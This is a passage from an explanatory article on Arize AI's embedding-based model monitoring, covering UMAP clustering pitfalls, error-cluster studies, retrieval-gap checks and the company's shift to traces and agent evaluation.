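Arize clusters points in the UMAP plot, which has two or three dimensions. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich et al., 2025), a review McInnes co-wrote, advises against this. It recommends clustering in more dimensions and using two-dimensional plots only to explore and communicate, because the plot's distortions will affect the clusters. McInnes had already mentioned clustering in five or ten dimensions as an option in the 2023 talk. The review describes results with this approach as promising but in need of more validation. In a reply on Arize's forum, its staff pointed users to EVoC, a newer clustering project designed for embeddings.

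UMAP can distort the data by splitting a single group in two. *EmbedOR* (2025) reports this in data on chimpanzee cells. In a drift plot, such a split could make one familiar topic look like two.

UMAP also starts from a partly random state, so its results can differ between runs. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran it up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets with default settings. Some plots barely changed, while others showed a different number of apparent clusters from one run to the next.

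A cluster that reappears when UMAP is run again may still be noise. Nylund and colleagues also ran UMAP on points from a single, featureless cloud. Every run produced almost the same plot, with dense and sparse patches that came from noise in the sample. Adding 1% to 5% random noise to the data before each run and taking the median position of each point reduced this false structure with little loss of quality on average. An engineer could use the same technique to check whether a cluster still appears after small changes to the data.

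Plots made with t-SNE, an older relative of UMAP, can exaggerate how separated clusters are. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that any t-SNE plot with well-separated clusters could also have come from data whose clusters are barely separated, because adding the same constant to every squared distance between points shrinks the relative differences without changing the plot. The proof doesn't cover UMAP, but UMAP has a similar property. It measures distances from each point relative to that point's nearest neighbour, so a constant added to every distance largely cancels out.

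Bergam and colleagues also proved that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the others. In their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters. If UMAP does this too, an engineer could overlook the strangest production inputs because they appear among familiar ones.

The distances between clusters are also unreliable. According to de Bodt and colleagues, distances in this kind of plot don't indicate how far apart the clusters are in the original data, though Arize tells users that closer clusters are more similar. An engineer who wants to know whether a new cluster resembles an old one should compare their original embeddings.

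Despite these problems, UMAP is one of the better tools for identifying clusters. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) cites research that found UMAP and t-SNE the most suitable projections for this task and PCA, a popular linear method, unsuitable.

WhyLabs, another monitoring company, argues in *How to Troubleshoot Embeddings Without Eye-balling t-SNE or UMAP Plots* that hovering over thousands of points is neither scalable nor precise. It proposes choosing reference points, such as a typical example of each handwritten digit, and tracking how far production data lie from them. A computer can repeat this every day without anyone looking at a plot. Arize's sorted clusters partly address this objection, since the engineer only has to open the first few. With WhyLabs' method, a new topic may show up as data far from every reference point, but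 someone still has to read the inputs to learn what the topic is.

### From a cluster to a correct diagnosis

Even a real cluster can lead to the wrong conclusion. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students and a model that detects objects in photographs. Each student saw 12 groups of images and described where the model seemed to fail. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, produced some of the groups by clustering embeddings while taking the model's errors into account. The others were random selections of errors.

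The researchers then looked for new images that matched each of the 180 descriptions, and found enough to test 136 of them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that object.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

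Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The study is small, and its photographs show everyday objects such as trains and broccoli, so the percentages may not hold for medical images or customer reviews.

Descriptions that fitted most of a group's images were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images shown fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all groups from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms select the errors within a topic and leave out the successes. A group might consist of snowy photographs that the model got wrong, even though it handles most snowy photographs well. All three students who saw a group agreed on its description in only a quarter of cases.

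Sorting Arize's clusters by accuracy can lead to the same mistake, because the clusters with the lowest accuracy are partly there by chance. Sorting by drift score avoids selecting clusters for their errors, but it doesn't show whether the model performs badly on the new inputs.

Later research has not settled how to evaluate such tools. *HiBug2* (2025) finds no standard procedure and notes that people may define the same group in very different ways. *CB-SLICE* (2026) scores its groups by how closely each matches a single known failure. This tests whether an algorithm can separate known failures, not whether people who see the groups reach correct conclusions.

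Defenders of these plots can accept most of this criticism. De Bodt and colleagues treat a plot as a source of hypotheses that need independent tests, and report that plots have helped them notice clusters of retracted papers and other surprises. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) takes a similar view of automatically discovered groups. Its tool takes a description in words and searches for all the inputs that match it, including those the model handles well.

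The online shop could apply this to its Spanish reviews. A language detector would count the Spanish reviews in the full baseline and production data, including any outside the cluster. The team could then label 30 randomly chosen Spanish production reviews and 30 others. With those 60 labels, the 52-point accuracy gap from the invented example would have a standard error of about 10 points, which is small enough to confirm the problem. Without the hypothesis, the team would have to label about 600 random reviews to get 30 in Spanish.

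These tests can rule out a false group, but they can't find one that the plot didn't show because it was too small or UMAP had mixed it with familiar data. To look for such groups, a team can search all production data for the inputs whose original embeddings are farthest from their nearest baseline embedding, and read those too.

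## Applying the method to language-model applications

A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so a team can count its errors by comparing its output with the correct labels, but a large language model writes free text, and two good answers to the same question may share few words. In a March 2024 interview, Cerebral Valley's *Arize is expanding the field of AI observability*, Dhinakaran said that teams used to rely on about five standard metrics for classification and ranking, but that with language models they had to judge things like made-up facts, repetition and the clarity of a summary.

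Drift is also harder to define. A team that uses a third-party model such as GPT-4 doesn't have the model's training data, so it can only compare production data with data from an earlier period or with examples it collected itself. Arize kept the clustering from its earlier method but let teams sort the clusters by answer quality as well as by drift.

### Clusters of prompts and responses

On April 26, Arize AI (2023) released Phoenix, a library that ran inside a data scientist's notebook. According to VentureBeat (2023), a user loaded the prompts people had typed to a chatbot and the chatbot's responses. Phoenix clustered them by their embeddings, had a language model score the responses, and plotted the results. The user could then export a group of bad answers to improve the chatbot. One example, similar to the Spanish reviews in Dhinakaran's 2022 article, was a group of questions from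 Spanish speakers that the chatbot answered incorrectly. Lopatecki, not Dhinakaran, spoke for Arize in both the press release and VentureBeat's report.

Three weeks later, on May 18, Arize AI (2023) added a similar procedure to its commercial product. Teams could sort clusters by a model's scores, user feedback or their own metric, and ask ChatGPT to analyze a cluster. They could also start from one bad response and search for others with similar embeddings. The usual remedy was to rewrite the prompt or fine-tune the model (train it further on better examples).

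A second model makes mistakes when it scores answers, but clustering can make its scores more useful. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 4% are bad. The second model, or judge, flags 80% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones:

- bad answers flagged: 0.80 × 400 = 320
- good answers flagged: 0.05 × 9,600 = 480

Most of the flagged answers are therefore fine, so an engineer who reads them one by one wastes more than half the effort. Now suppose 50 of the answers form a cluster about one product, and 45 of those are bad. The judge flags about 36 of the 50, or 72%, so the cluster stands out clearly against the 8% flagged among all answers.

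This works only if the judge's mistakes have little to do with the topic. A judge that wrongly marks down answers in Spanish would push a Spanish cluster to the top of the list even if every answer in it were correct.

A low average score may also show that a cluster has problems without showing how serious they are. According to the AI Engineer conference's profile of Arize co-founder Dhinakaran, she found in experiments that documents with very different error rates could receive similarly extreme grades. She recommends that judges explain their verdicts, because an explanation can show an engineer whether the chatbot misunderstood the question or used the wrong document.

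### Looking for missing documents

Many companies want a chatbot to answer from their own documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system divides these documents into passages and computes an embedding for each. It then embeds each question, fetches the passages with the most similar embeddings, and gives the language model the question and those passages. Dhinakaran told Cerebral Valley that it is hard to know whether such a system fetches the right documents, and that the model often adds claims that aren't in the documents.

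HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Monitor embedding drift for LLMs deployed from Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* (2024) suggests monitoring the embeddings of both the reference documents and users' questions for changes over time. Phoenix also plotted the questions and passages together so that an engineer could look for groups of questions with no passage nearby.

Suppose a company makes coffee machines, and its support chatbot receives 5,000 questions a week. The company starts selling a coffee grinder, but nobody adds the grinder's manual to the chatbot's documents. Soon 300 questions a week are about the grinder. In a random sample of 500 questions, about 30 are about the grinder, and they form a cluster that contains no passages from the chatbot's documents.

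The chatbot may answer even when it has no relevant information. If it always fetches the four closest passages, it will fetch four about coffee machines and may tell a customer to clean the grinder with descaling fluid. An engineer who reads the cluster can see what is missing. After the company adds the manual, its passages should appear near these questions in the plot.

The number of passages in a cluster is a poor measure of how well the documents cover a topic. The same plot might show 40 questions about refunds and one passage that answers all of them. With passages as the baseline, the formula inferred earlier for Arize's cluster drift score gives −1 for the grinder cluster and (1 − 40)/(1 + 40), or about −0.95, for the refund cluster. The scores are almost equal, although only the grinder lacks documents. If the plot shows only a sample of the passages, the refund passage may be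 missing, and the two clusters will then look the same.

### Three checks and how they fit together

In Arize AI's *Retrieval with Embeddings*, the check for missing documents comes last of three. A team first finds out which questions the chatbot answers badly, then whether it fetched relevant passages, and only then whether suitable documents exist. Arize lists a strength and a weakness for each check:

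| Question | How to measure it | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer right? | User feedback or a language model's judgement | Most relevant measure of the application | Hard to tell what to fix |
| Are the fetched documents relevant? | A language model's judgement of each document | Measures retrieval directly | Needs extra calls to a language model |
| Are documents missing? | Groups of questions far from any document | Highlights whole groups of questions | Finds broad missing topics, but not small gaps |

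Together, these results narrow down the cause. If an answer is wrong although the fetched passages are relevant, the language model probably used them incorrectly or not at all. If the passages are irrelevant but a good one exists, the search failed to find it. In the grinder example, the answers are wrong, the passages are irrelevant, and no better ones exist, so someone has to write or add documents.

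For the second check, Phoenix could calculate standard search metrics for each cluster. Precision at k is the share of the first k fetched passages that are relevant. Mean reciprocal rank is the average, across queries, of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage. If the only relevant passage comes second out of four, precision at 4 is 0.25 and the reciprocal rank is 0.5. NDCG gives more credit to relevant passages near the top of the list.

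If the coffee company's chatbot fetches four passages for each of 5,000 questions a week, having a judge assess each passage separately takes 20,000 extra calls a week. A random sample of 500 questions would need only 2,000 calls and would still include about 30 questions on the grinder. The embedding check needs no extra calls, because the system has already computed the embeddings to answer the questions.

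### What distance can't show about an answer

Some distance between a question and the passage that answers it is normal. "Why is my coffee cold?" is short and informal, while the manual's passage on water temperature is long and technical. Suppose this difference in form contributes a fixed distance f, and a difference in topic contributes a distance t at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem,

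distance = √(f² + t²)

With f = 0.5, a question and a passage on exactly the same topic are 0.5 apart. A topic difference of 0.3 increases the distance only to about 0.58, and one of 0.6 increases it to about 0.78. Large differences in topic remain visible, but the difference in form partly hides small ones. This may be one reason the check misses small gaps.

A team can allow for this by collecting a few hundred questions that its documents are known to answer and measuring how far each is from its closest passage. A new group of questions deserves attention if its distances are well above these. The team should again compare the original embeddings, since a UMAP plot may separate questions from passages just because they differ in form.

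A passage may be very close to a question without answering it. After the company adds the grinder's manual, a customer may ask whether the grinder has a child lock. The closest passage, about the power button, might be as close to that question as other passages are to questions the manual does answer. The embedding shows that the passage is about the grinder's controls, but not that it leaves out the lock. A person or a language model judging relevance can notice the omission by reading the passage, so the second check catches some gaps that the third misses.

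Distance is even less useful for judging whether a response is true. Suppose the chatbot tells a customer that the grinder has a five-year warranty when the right figure is two years. Many embedding models compute one vector for each word or part of a word and average them. If the response has 50 such vectors and one of them changes by a distance D, the average moves by only

D / 50

The other vectors would also change slightly, because these models take context into account, but the wrong answer could still be very close to the right one. A correct answer that is much longer or in another language may be farther away. The centroid is an average, so it similarly dilutes a small group of inputs. Embeddings can group all the answers about warranties, but a person or a language model must check the figure.

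### From embeddings to traces

An early version of *ML Observability in your notebook*, the PyPI page from which programmers installed Phoenix, described Phoenix as a library that used embeddings to find problematic groups of inputs. A later version listed traces first, evaluations by language models second and embedding analysis third.

A trace is a record of each step an application takes to answer a request. For the coffee company's chatbot, it would include the question, the passages fetched, the full text sent to the language model and the response. If the chatbot can also look up orders, the trace shows which lookup it chose and which order number it used. An embedding of the final response doesn't show these steps, so a polite, fluent message about the wrong customer's order would probably have an embedding close to those of messages about the correct order.

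By March 2024, Dhinakaran was describing Phoenix mainly as a way for developers to see which steps of an application went wrong or took too long, and to run evaluations while building it. She mentioned embeddings only when Cerebral Valley asked about models that handle images, audio and video. She said Arize would soon let teams use embeddings to see which types of images or generated outputs a model handled badly.

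According to the summaries in her profile, Dhinakaran's 2025 conference talks continued in this direction and dealt with agents, which are language models that choose and use software tools over many steps. She recommended testing separately whether an agent picks the right tool, passes it the right information, takes sensible steps and keeps track of a long conversation. Arize, which she co-founded, still saw a use for embeddings elsewhere. In *Engineering Better Evals*, Ngo (2025) discussed embedding-based guardrails, or automatic safety checks, as one option alongside traces, human feedback and judgements by language models.

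In *The Future of Evals*, Dhinakaran (2026) attributed the shift to changes in the applications. In 2023 they answered a prompt, whereas agents now work through long tasks and hand parts of them to other agents. Alyx, an Arize agent, lost context, failed to detect when it had finished and sometimes got stuck in loops. Judges with a fixed list of criteria didn't catch all of these failures, so Dhinakaran recommended also using an agent as a judge. She presented Signal, an Arize agent that reads traces, looks for recurring problems and can propose code changes.

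Signal, much like the embedding plots of 2022, is meant to find problems that nobody thought to look for. It can detect some that the plots could not, such as an agent that calls the same tool over and over. But Dhinakaran gave no figures for how many problems Signal finds or how often it reports false ones. She said that Arize runs more than 100 million evaluations a month, but that number measures how much customers use the evaluations, not how accurate they are.

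### What Arize's products still support

Arize removed embeddings, the UMAP plot and the related programming interfaces from Phoenix in version 13, according to Arize Phoenix's upgrade guide, *Migrations*. The check for missing documents relied on the UMAP plot. *Migrations* gives no reason for the removal, and Arize AI's *Phoenix 13.0* (2026), the release announcement of February 14, doesn't mention it.

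A March 2026 copy of Arize AI's online instructions, *Embeddings Analysis*, still describes Phoenix's drift chart and clusters, so readers may look for features that current versions lack.

Later releases have concentrated on other functions. Arize AI's *arize-phoenix 22.0.1*, the package description for a November 2026 version, presents Phoenix as a tool for tracing, evaluation, datasets and experiments. Arize AI's release notes (2026) list a relevance check, added in August, that also covers results from web searches and databases. Phoenix can therefore still help with the first two of the three checks. It also records the cost of calls to embedding models, but those records don't help users find missing documents.

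A team can run the third check without a plot by reading the questions farthest from any passage, much as it would look for production data far from the baseline. Many retrieval systems already calculate these distances. UMAP and HDBSCAN are also available separately.

Arize's commercial product, Arize AX, kept its embedding tools until at least mid-2026. In May, Arize AI's *Embedding and Cluster Analyzer* still described the plots, clusters and drift scores, and in June Arize AI's *Embeddings FAQ* still explained how to set an alarm on Euclidean distance. Arize files both pages under computer vision. For language-model applications, Arize AI's *Arize AX or Arize Phoenix* (2026) recommends the same basic routine in both products: record traces, evaluate them, collect examples and test changes. In October, Arize AI's *Release Notes* (2026) announced that AX could evaluate a whole trace or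 conversation from a saved dataset as a unit, instead of evaluating each row separately.

On August 13, Dynatrace (2026) announced an agreement to buy Arize for $915 million, about $815 million of it in cash. Daws reported on October 2 that Dynatrace had completed the purchase. Under the agreement, Dhinakaran and Lopatecki were to join Dynatrace, where Lopatecki would continue to lead the Arize team.
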